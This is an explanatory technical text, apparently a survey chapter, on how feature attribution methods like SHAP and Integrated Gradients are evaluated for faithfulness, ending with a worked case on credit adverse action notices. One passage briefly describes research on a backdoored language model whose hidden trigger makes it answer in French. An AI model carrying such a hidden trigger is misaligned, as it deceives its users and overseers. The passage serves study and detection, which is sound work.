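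A common way to estimate the scores is to sample sets of features and fit the scores to the resulting values of v by weighted least squares. In a limited sample, a disconnected pixel may by chance appear more often in sets with a high v, and it then receives some credit. A user with access to the weights can check for disconnected pixels directly. Minimal sufficient sets never include them, though Kar and colleagues' faster method took between 3 minutes and an hour on average to find such a set.

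### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Even exact scores may not be enough to answer simple questions about a model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

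Suppose a function f has one input feature, x = 1, and the replacement value is 0. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever the method. The four functions below are all continuous.

| Output for x up to 0.5 | Output for x above 0.5 | What a small increase at x = 1 does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | raises the output | 1 |
| 3x | 2 − x | lowers the output | 1 |
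| 2x | 1 | nothing | 1 |
| −x | x − 1 | raises the output | 0 |

A score of 1 is compatible with the output rising, falling or staying the same, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who made this mistaken inference when they took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

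The general theorem concerns how a model responds when one feature varies within a chosen distance of its actual value. Suppose we want to distinguish two possible responses, such as rising and falling, using only the attribution. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of recognising a rising model, over all rising models in the class, and the sensitivity the lowest probability of recognising a falling one. For any complete and linear method,

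specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee more than guessing does.

The proof fixes a flexible model's response near the input's actual value and adjusts its outputs further away until the score equals any chosen number. A model that rises near the actual value and one that falls there can then have the same score, so no test based only on the score can distinguish them. The argument assumes that some replacement values lie outside the chosen neighbourhood and that the class of models is rich enough to contain the adjusted functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

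Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical questions:

- Recourse: would raising a feature, such as an applicant's income, increase or decrease the output?
- Spurious features: does the output respond at all to small changes in a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

Despite the theorem, the attribution scores still divide the difference between the model's actual score and its average score, and for linear models they show the direction of each feature's effect. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't establish whether the models people train cause such errors. Bilodeau and colleagues offer evidence that they do. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution score disagreed with the direction of the effect between 25% and 50% of the time.

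They also trained ten networks on each of eight real data sets and tested whether attributions could answer the two questions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. On simple tabular data, LIME and methods based on the gradient at the input could do better, but on images every method was close to guessing. The gradient has a provable advantage for small enough changes, because it measures the response near the input and does not depend on distant replacement values, but it is not a reliable guide to larger changes.

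### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. They used this method to find the correct answers for their own experiments. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the input in which only that feature varied, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They answered the recourse question by comparing the average output for the higher values with the average for the lower ones, and the question about spurious features by measuring how much the output varied.

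For a table with 30 features, this takes 600 evaluations of the model. The result directly measures the behaviour in question, so there is no attribution to misinterpret. However, it covers only the values tried and would miss a narrow jump in the output between two of them. Ruling out such a jump requires a verifier or a known limit on how fast the output can change.

We also have to choose which features to vary together. With 30 features there are 435 pairs and many more larger groups. The majority model for job applicants shows why the choice matters. For a man with a degree, changing only the recorded sex, the title or the degree has no effect, because the other two still form a majority. But if we change sex and title together, as they would differ for a real woman with a degree, the model rejects the applicant.

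## Testing a finished attribution

Running a model on chosen inputs can also test an attribution that some method has already produced. Most tests change part of the input, record how the score responds, and check whether the response fits the attribution. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight such tests into three families:

- Correspondence: the attribution's scores should match the changes in the model's score.
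- Dependence: disturbing the cited features should change the model's score.
- Retained support: the cited features should keep the model's score high by themselves, or changing the other features should make little difference.

They write all eight in one form, the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν.

Here e is the explanation, x the input and s the model's score. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs we compare with x, ℓ rates the model's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the ratings, usually by averaging. A reported faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless we know ν, ℓ and 𝒜.

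### Do the scores predict the changes?

Explanation infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats an attribution φ as a set of predictions:

INFD(φ) = E[ ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )² ].

We subtract a random change I from the input. The predicted fall in the score is φ·I, the sum of each feature's attribution multiplied by its change. An infidelity of 0 means that every prediction was right.

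We can calculate this for the network x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) at the input (1,1,1,1), using the attributions A = (1, 0, 0, 0) and B = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) from the first section. Each change sets one or two of the four features to 0.

| Features set to 0 at once | Infidelity of A | Infidelity of B |
|---|---|---|
| one | 0 | 0.094 |
| two | 0.167 | 0.125 |

A is better if we change one feature at a time, and B is better if we change two. Both rows use the same formula, so the same named test can rank two attributions in either order, depending on ν.

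Faithfulness correlation (Bhatt et al., 2020) replaces random sets of n features with baseline values and measures how well the resulting drop in the model's output correlates with the sum of each set's attributions. For pairs of features, the correlation is 0.71 for A and 0.87 for B.

Unlike infidelity, this test does not depend on the scale of the scores. If we multiply every score in B by ten, the correlation is still 0.87, but the infidelity for pairs rises from 0.125 to 21.5. Correlation therefore suits someone who reads the scores as relative importance, while infidelity is better for predicting how much the output will change.

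The correlation is undefined when every replacement has the same effect. This happens, for example, when no single feature can change the output and n is 1. A program that returns 0 in such a case would wrongly suggest that the attribution is unfaithful.

### Removing the cited features or keeping only them

Other tests need only a set of cited features or a ranking. DeYoung and colleagues (2020) defined two tests for a rationale R in a text:

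comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

The score s is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the rationale. Low sufficiency is also good because it means the rationale alone keeps the score high. To test an attribution this way, we use its k highest-ranked features as the rationale.

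The rationales we compare have to be the same length, because citing the whole text always gives a sufficiency value of 0, which looks perfect. DeYoung and colleagues also average the results over several lengths, from the top 1% of a text's tokens to the top 50%.

A negative sufficiency value is another warning sign. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.8 probability of being positive, and gives the rationale alone a probability of 0.95. The sufficiency value is −0.15, which counts as better than the perfect score of 0, even though the rationale leaves out the words that lowered the probability.

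Deletion and insertion curves test a whole ranking of features. For a deletion curve, we replace the features one step at a time, from most to least important, and plot the score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. For an insertion curve, we start from an uninformative version of the input, such as a blurred photograph, and restore the features in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

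A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the fall in the score over the first L steps:

AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] Σ E[ s(x) − s(xₖ) ], for k from 0 to L,

where xₖ is the input after we replace the k highest-ranked features. In their main experiments, Samek and colleagues ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced them with random values. IROF, another version for images, also removes whole regions, as Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, explains. It ranks each region by its average attribution.

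These tests count only falls in the score as evidence for an attribution. Agarwal and colleagues (2022) instead add noise to the highest-ranked features and measure the absolute change in the prediction. The two approaches disagree about features that lower the score. If removing a feature raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9, its comprehensiveness is −0.3, but the absolute change is 0.3. An attribution that correctly ranks features by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, would therefore do badly on tests that use the signed change.

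### Opposite rankings

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree completely. Suppose a network computes

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄),

the input is (1,1,1,1), and we replace missing features with 0.

| Rationale | Output from the rationale alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁, x₂} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
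| {x₁, x₃} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each rationale gets the best possible score on one test and the worst on the other. In the terms used earlier for single decisions, {x₁, x₂} is a minimal sufficient set and {x₁, x₃} is a contrastive set. x₁ and x₂ together guarantee the output, but removing them has no effect because x₃ and x₄ guarantee it too. Removing x₁ and x₃ takes one feature from each pair, so neither pair still guarantees the output, but x₁ and x₃ cannot produce the output by themselves.

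The curves disagree in the same way.

| Ranking | Area under the insertion curve | Area under the deletion curve | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness by the difference between the two areas. In this example, that difference is 0 for all 24 possible rankings, because each gains as much on one curve as it loses on the other. Two very different rankings can therefore get the same combined number, so reporting both areas is better.

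Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict at once. Their example has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions and take the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale.

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
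|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | {x₁, x₂} | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | {x₂, x₃} | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | {x₃, x₄} | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it comes last on the other two tests. The function is fairly ordinary, since restoring a feature never lowers its score.

### Different claims or unreliable tests?

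Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible causes of disagreement between faithfulness tests. People might mean different things by faithfulness, complete a shared but incomplete definition in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. The researchers think the second cause best explains the disagreement between the tests they study. Their functional reproduces each test's ranking exactly, so the tests differ in the quantity they define and not just in how accurately they measure it. The researchers leave open whether some choices, such as the replacement value, are merely part of the measurement.

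Others argue that some of the tests don't work well enough. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concludes that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, and found that measures for heat maps did not capture the same notion of fidelity. Sarpong and Commey add that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful.

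Both views can be right about different disagreements. Measurement error cannot explain the reversals in the tables above, because those values are exact. But if a test's ranking of two methods changes when we repeat it with new random noise, a difference in claims doesn't justify the change. To check for this, we can decide what we are using the attribution to claim, choose a test that fits that claim, and then vary only the settings that should not matter to it. If the ranking changes, the test is unreliable for this use.

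### Inputs the network has never seen

A photograph with a tenth of its pixels blacked out looks unlike anything in most training sets. If the network's score falls, the missing pixels may have mattered, or the network may have responded to the strange black areas. Akter notes that results depend on the baseline, the replacement values, the choice of regions and the order of the changes, and so treats these tests as complementary evidence rather than definitive measures.

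Testing an attribution by switching one feature at a time can be misleading when features are correlated. In correlated XOR, the label is X₁ XOR X₂, and X₄ and X₅ are always the opposites of X₂ and X₃. Suppose a network is right on all eight rows that occur and outputs 0 for the 24 inputs that never occur. Its output for the row (1,0,0,1,1) is 1. Switching X₁ gives a row whose label is 0, and switching any other feature gives an impossible input, for which the output is also 0. All five features therefore look equally important, including X₃ and X₅, which are unrelated to the label. This result correctly describes the function at that row, but it doesn't show how the network distinguishes the rows that occur.

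A simple control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen features. Suppose blacking out the top 10% of pixels lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.3. If blacking out a random 10% lowers it to 0.35, most of the drop has little to do with which pixels the attribution ranked highest. In the correlated XOR example, this control would reveal the problem, because removing a random feature lowers the output as much as removing a cited one.

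Another control is to repeat the test with a different replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does this on 1,000 images, because earlier work had found that insertion and deletion curves can be sensitive to such settings. It also optimises attributions directly for the areas under both curves. This is reasonable if the curves define a good ranking, but it may also find pixels that work only because of how the network responds to partly replaced images. A replacement not used in the optimisation therefore gives a fairer test.

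### Retraining without the cited features

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the features of every training and test example.
2. In each example, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked features with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training examples and measure its accuracy on the altered test examples.
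4. Repeat this for larger shares, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen features.

One test removes the features that an attribution method ranks highest, then trains a new network on the altered examples. If the method finds informative features, accuracy should fall faster than with random removal. In the original experiments on photographs, many popular methods did no better than random removal. The new network has learned from altered examples, so they are familiar to it. But it is not the network the attribution explains, and it may have learned to use other features.

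Network A, which computes X₁ XOR X₂, shows the difference. The table gives the accuracy on the eight rows of correlated XOR when we set one feature to 0 in every row.

| Feature removed | Accuracy of A without retraining | Best accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 50% | 50% |
| X₂ | 50% | 100% |
| X₃ | 100% | 100% |
| X₄ | 100% | 100% |
| X₅ | 100% | 100% |

Network A relies on X₂, so a faithful attribution has to include it. But a new network trained without X₂ can use X₄ instead and make no errors, so removing X₂ looks as harmless as removing the useless X₃. Only removing X₁ lowers the accuracy after retraining, and X₁ is also the only strongly relevant feature. ROAR thus comes close to Kohavi and John's performance-based definition of strong relevance, which concerns the label and not any particular network.

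Removing two features at a time doesn't solve the problem. Accuracy falls to 50% without {X₁, X₂}, both of which A uses, and also without {X₂, X₄}, although A doesn't use X₄. ROAR therefore gives the correct rationale and the wrong one the same score here.

The position of the replaced features can also reveal the label. Suppose a method selects exactly the pixels that form a handwritten digit, and we replace them with grey. The grey area still has the shape of the digit, so a new network can learn to recognize it with high accuracy. ROAR would then give the method a poor result even though it found the right pixels.

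Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their functional because it changes the model as well as the input. ROAR is still useful for finding which features contain information about the label that the others can't replace. It also takes a lot of compute, since comparing five attribution methods at five levels of removal, with five random seeds for each combination, requires 125 training runs.

### Randomising the weights

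In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that randomises the network's weights and keeps the input the same. An attribution method fails if its map hardly changes. One can measure the change with rank correlation, for example. In another version of the test, one trains a second network on the same inputs with shuffled labels and compares the two networks' maps.

Passing this check is weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that used the weights only to generate random scores would pass, since its map would change completely with every new set of weights.

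Failing the test is more informative than passing it but not conclusive, because part of a map may be correct for both the trained and the randomized network. Suppose we explain a linear model's output for the input (1,1,0,0,0,0,0,0). We multiply each weight by its input, which gives the correct contribution when the replacement value is 0. If the first two weights are 3 and −2 after training, the map is (3,−2,0,0,0,0,0,0). If random weights of 1 and 4 replace them, the map is (1,4,0,0,0,0,0,0). If we ignore the signs, as many heat maps do, the rank correlation between the two maps is 0.96, even though both weights have changed and the order of the two features has reversed.

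The high correlation comes from the six zeros, which are correct for both models. Most pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit are black, so the same thing can happen there. Later critics warned about confounding factors like this. Comparing only the non-zero features, with their signs, would reveal the difference between the models.

Researchers still use the randomisation check, usually together with other tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* describes a common version that adds random noise to the network's layers. The paper applies its randomisation test to only 100 of its 1,000 images because the test takes so much computation.

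### Planting a feature that the network has to use

We don't know which features an ordinary network uses, so we have nothing to compare an attribution with. Some researchers therefore build data that forces a network to use a particular feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), an early example, modifies existing data sets. It first reassigns labels to weaken their connection with the original features, then adds a new feature, such as a watermark, that predicts the new labels. A good attribution should assign importance to the pixels changed by adding this feature, which are called the effective region.

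Suppose we give every photograph a random label of 0 or 1, add a watermark to those labelled 1, and train a network to predict the labels. The labels must be random because a network could predict the original ones by recognising the object, without using the watermark. With random labels, a network that doesn't use the watermark can be right only half the time. If the network is right on 98% of new photographs, adding or removing the watermark must change its decision for at least 96% of them, since it will be right on only half of the rest. An attribution that gives the watermarked area no importance is then clearly wrong.

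The details of a correct map are harder to specify. The network may recognise a 400-pixel watermark from ten of its pixels, so a faithful map doesn't have to cover the whole region. A faithful map can also assign importance outside the region, because the network may use a suppressor there to cancel noise in the planted feature.

Photographs without the watermark have not been changed, so their effective region would be empty. But the network may have predicted 0 because the watermark was missing from its usual place, and a faithful map could mark that place as important.

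More recent benchmarks use fully artificial data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that a correct model should use from those that influence the model's prediction. It tests attributions against the features that influence the prediction, even if some are spurious. Controlled artificial data lets us change a feature without the artefacts that removing one from natural data often leaves.

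The framework represents the correct answer as a list of true contributions, one per feature. For a function such as 3x₁ + x₂, with 0 as the replacement value, most definitions agree on these contributions. For x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), A and B are each correct by some definition, as we saw with Shapley values. So even if we know a function completely, we don't have a single list to test against unless the function is simple or we have already decided what the scores should mean.

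Simple functions are still good for finding mistakes in attribution methods. *XAI-Units* (2025) borrows the idea of unit tests from software development, where programmers check small parts of a program separately. *AttributionLab* (2023) presents its artificial settings as a laboratory for testing methods before people rely on them, though it acknowledges that these settings may look primitive next to real networks. A method may pass such tests and still fail on a large network.

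### Comparing several models

We can test an attribution method without knowing each feature's exact contribution by training two models, one of which relies on a feature more than the other does. A good method should give that feature more importance in the first model. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a data set, models and measures for such comparisons, and found that some widely used methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important. The watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues, described earlier, were comparisons of this kind.

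The same approach helps when equally accurate models get different explanations. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) includes a measure called divergence consistency. If two models' explanations have different top features, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than to the other's.

Suppose network A computes X₁ XOR X₂ and network B computes NOT (X₁ XOR X₄). One explanation attributes A's output to X₂, and another attributes B's output to X₄. Flipping X₂ changes only A's output, and flipping X₄ changes only B's, so both explanations pass the test. Their disagreement therefore reflects a real difference between the networks. If we exchanged the two explanations, both would fail.

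The paper also measures how often changing a model's top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing its bottom-ranked one. This is a modest requirement, because with 30 features a method could put the other 28 in any order and still get a perfect result. The paper's explanation fragility index helps fill this gap by counting low-ranked features that noticeably change the prediction or the explanation.

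### Language models trained to handle missing words

Training the model on inputs with missing parts addresses the problem of strange inputs more directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does this for Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. During training, a mask symbol replaces a random share of the words, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. Masking a word later to test whether it mattered therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input. Ordinary language models, which learn to predict the next word, usually have no such symbol.

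The paper measures the importance of word i for an output y as

αᵢ = ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x with word i masked),

where ℓ_y is the model's raw score for y. Under the paper's definition, given in the first section, an attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of such changes to within a tolerance and the model's training has covered them.

Steerling-8B computes its input attributions with Integrated Gradients, using the mask symbol as the baseline. Whether these scores meet the tolerance depends on how we move from the baseline to the input. For example, we can write the four-feature function in a smooth form, x₁(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃), and use 0 as the baseline. If we move one feature at a time and keep the others at 1, the scores are (1, 0, 0, 0), which exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature. If we move all the features together, as Integrated Gradients normally does, the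 scores are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0). The prediction for removing x₁ is wrong by 1/3, so the attribution passes with a tolerance of 0.4 but fails with 0.2.

Training prepares the model for masked words, but not for all the inputs that Integrated Gradients uses. The method uses points between the mask symbol and the actual word, while in training each position contains one or the other. This does not affect a test that masks whole words.

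Masking a word resembles conditional replacement, because the model learns to fill in missing words from their context. If two words in a prompt provide the same information, masking either one may have little effect, so both can get low scores even though the answer depends on that information. Testing words one at a time would miss this dependence, just as testing features one at a time misses the joint effect of x₂ and x₃ in the four-feature network.

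The proposal makes the requirement testable, but there is less evidence that Steerling-8B meets it. The paper defines four interpretability measures for the model, but they all concern its internal concepts rather than whether the scores for input words predict the effects of masking. The evidence also comes from the model's developer, Guide Labs. The proposal identifies the problem with existing models that never learned to handle masked words, but doesn't solve it.

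### Attribution to a model's internal features

Researchers also attribute outputs to internal features of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. An advantage of internal features is that we can switch one off or strengthen it, then compare the effect with its attribution. But these features are not inputs, so these tests are only a limited guide to input attribution.

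Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, on sentences from film reviews. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from the internal features whether a review was positive. They used SHAP to measure how much each of 116 internal features contributed to the classifiers' scores.

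Each test of the attributions strengthened one internal feature and measured the change in the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows rank correlations between the attributions and these changes.

| Attribution | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
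| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP partly predicted which features had large effects, but not whether they made the model more positive or more negative. Neither of its correlations with direction was statistically significant. The plain weights of the linear classifier predicted direction much better than SHAP did, but predicted size less well.

The SHAP attributions explain a classifier's score, while the test measures the language model's choice of words, so these results don't show that SHAP was unfaithful to the classifiers. A classifier can use an internal feature that the language model hardly uses when it chooses between two words. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this test because people who study such features usually want to know about the language model.

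The study also shows why agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness. For the small neural network, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Methods that rely on similar calculations can agree because they make the same mistakes.

A method can do well on a test that switches off internal features just by recognising which features are active, because switching off an inactive feature has no effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed ran such a test on individual sentences and compared two kinds of SHAP score, one computed for the sentence itself and one averaged over many sentences. With the linear classifier, the sentence's own scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the size of the effects across all features, compared with −0.27 for the averages.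 Among active features only, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29, and the difference between them was not significant.

Predicting an effect's size is also different from finding the feature that controls a behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies backdoors, hidden triggers that make a language model behave differently, in this case by answering in French. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each internal feature. In one late layer, three features ranked in the top 20 by attribution on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts. The paper uses this layer to argue that attribution should be kept separate from intervention. A late feature can rank highly because it helps produce the French words, even if changing it does not control the backdoor.

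Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on planted changes, whose cause they knew. They added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, or deleted the one emotional word from a sentence. They measured how often SHAP ranked an internal feature that had changed above one that had not. It did so 79% of the time after an addition and 52% after a deletion, when guessing would give 50%. Yet the model's preference between the two test words shifted in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions.

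Their explanation is that deleting a word changes many features, each by too little to detect. Switching features off is also a poor way to study the effect of a missing word. If deleting the word leaves a feature inactive, setting that feature to zero changes nothing, even when its inactivity caused the new output.

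## Choosing a criterion for a use, with a refused loan as the case

The right test for an attribution depends on how people will use it. A refused loan is a good case because US law sets out the use in some detail. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its principal reasons in an adverse action notice. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of them.

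### What counts as a reason in law

According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any that were principal reasons. It has to name the real factor, such as the age of a car in the CFPB's example, even if the applicant can't see what that factor has to do with creditworthiness. The notice therefore has to explain the lender's model, not what makes people repay loans.

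The attribution also has to explain the right model. Lenders often use a credit score from another company, and a separate law requires them to disclose the key factors behind that score. Listing those factors does not satisfy Regulation B, because they explain the score rather than the lender's decision.

The official interpretation doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The interpretation also doesn't require any single method of selecting reasons. The CFPB gives two example methods, both of which pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

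Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires a total of 90. The applicant has 65.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the passing score | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 30 | 35 |

If the notice gives only one reason, that reason is payment history under the first average and time in the current job under the second. Either reason complies with the rules.

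Since the total is a sum, raising one factor to its average adds that factor's shortfall, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley value of each factor is the same shortfall, so only the choice of average matters. This is no longer true when factors interact in a model. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two examples, but a neural network doesn't give separate points for each factor, so it is unclear what the results should resemble.

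### The rules after 2025 and 2026

Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which addresses complex models, a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own model is no defence. A note in the circular adds that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) addresses lenders' use of artificial intelligence and of the sample forms in Regulation B.

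The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025), it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and announced that it was also reducing its enforcement. The circulars were non-binding guidance, so withdrawing them did not change the act or Regulation B.

A rule of 22 April 2026 changed Regulation B. According to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes. The summary lists no change to the notices, and Shanklin and colleagues report that the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently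 because of a protected characteristic remain. The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives an effective date of 21 July 2026.

### From Shapley values to a notice

Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a way to select reasons in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The bank later applied for a patent on it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe the procedure, the lender does the following:

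1. It groups related features into factors that it could name to an applicant. Several measures of credit history might form one factor.
2. It chooses a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. It takes the log-odds of default as the score. If p is the predicted probability of default, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), so a higher score counts against the applicant.
4. It calculates each factor's Shapley value, taking the replacement values from the reference profile.
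5. It reports the factors with the largest values.

The lender has to decide how strong the reference profile should be. Nair and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a profile at the 75th percentile, in the favourable direction, of every predictor. Many approved applicants are not that strong on everything. If an applicant has an average income, like most people the lender approves, comparison with this profile will still count income against them. Income could then displace a reason that does separate the applicant from approved applicants.

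Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval boundary. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who just qualified. This comparison also shows applicants where they fell short, and it resembles the CFPB's first example. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows it, since one reference they discuss is the point on the boundary closest to the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues seem right about what helps applicants, but the law doesn't require such a reference, because the CFPB's other example uses the average of all applicants.

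### When two factors count only together

Even with a fixed reference, Shapley values may not select the reasons that matter most to an applicant. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors that count against an applicant. A short credit history and high utilisation (using a large share of available credit) add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. A delinquency (overdue debt) adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

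Suppose the applicant's log-odds of default are 1.5, a probability of 82%, and the lender refuses anyone above −2, a probability of about 12%. The reference profile has none of the four problems, so its log-odds are 1.5 − 9.5 = −8.

Short history gets the whole 4 in the half of the orders where it comes after high utilisation, and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is 2. Utilisation also gets 2, for the same reason. Delinquency gets 3 and inquiries get 2.5, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries.

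| Factor corrected | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds | New log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | −2.5 | approve |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | −2.5 | approve |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | refuse |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1 | refuse |

The notice omits short history and high utilisation, the only two factors that would each reverse the refusal if corrected alone. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. If each factor can take only the applicant's value or the reference value, short history and high utilisation are both necessary for the refusal, so they appear in every minimal sufficient set. Adding either delinquency or inquiries to them is enough to guarantee the refusal.

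We could instead rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. The notice would then list short history and high utilisation, but correcting both removes only 4, no more than correcting one. Correcting delinquency and either history or utilisation gives the largest fall from two corrections.

| Two reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Fall from correcting one | Fall from correcting both |
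|---|---|---|---|
| delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 3 or 2.5 | 5.5 |
| short history and high utilisation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| short history and delinquency | 5 | 4 or 3 | 7 |

Each column leads to a different notice. A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem here by listing every factor, but real credit models usually have more factors than a notice has room for.

Testing the notice doesn't settle the matter, because a test can have the same preference built in. Shanklin and colleagues prove that picking the largest Shapley values is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation that compares each fall in the score with the share of the notice's reasons in the replaced group. If there are m factors, a particular group of d factors has a weight proportional to

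1 / [ C(m, d) · d · (m − d) ],

where C(m, d) is the number of groups of that size. In the loan example, the correlation is 0.69 for delinquency and inquiries and 0.43 for short history and high utilisation. A lender that used this test would always find that its Shapley notice had the best possible score for a notice of that length.

The grouping of features also affects the ranking. If the lender had combined history and utilisation into one factor called "credit record", that factor would have a Shapley value of 4 and rank first. The notice would then mention the problem less specifically, and Regulation B requires specific reasons.

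Moving the reference closer to the approval boundary can also help. Suppose the reference differs from the applicant only in having a longer history. Its log-odds are −2.5, just inside the approved range, and the attribution assigns the whole difference of 4 to short history. But a reference that differs only in having low utilisation is equally close, and using it assigns the whole difference to utilisation. A lender that uses only one of these references will leave out a factor that matters just as much.

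### When either factor is enough

Ranking factors by single corrections can fail too. Shanklin and colleagues consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. Suppose either a short history or high utilisation now adds the 4, and having both adds no more. The applicant has both, and everything else stays the same.

Correcting only the history or only the utilisation leaves the penalty in place, because the other factor still triggers it. Each factor therefore scores 0 when corrected alone, although correcting both would remove the penalty of 4 and reverse the refusal. The Shapley values are still 2 each, because whichever factor comes first in the ordering now gets the whole 4.

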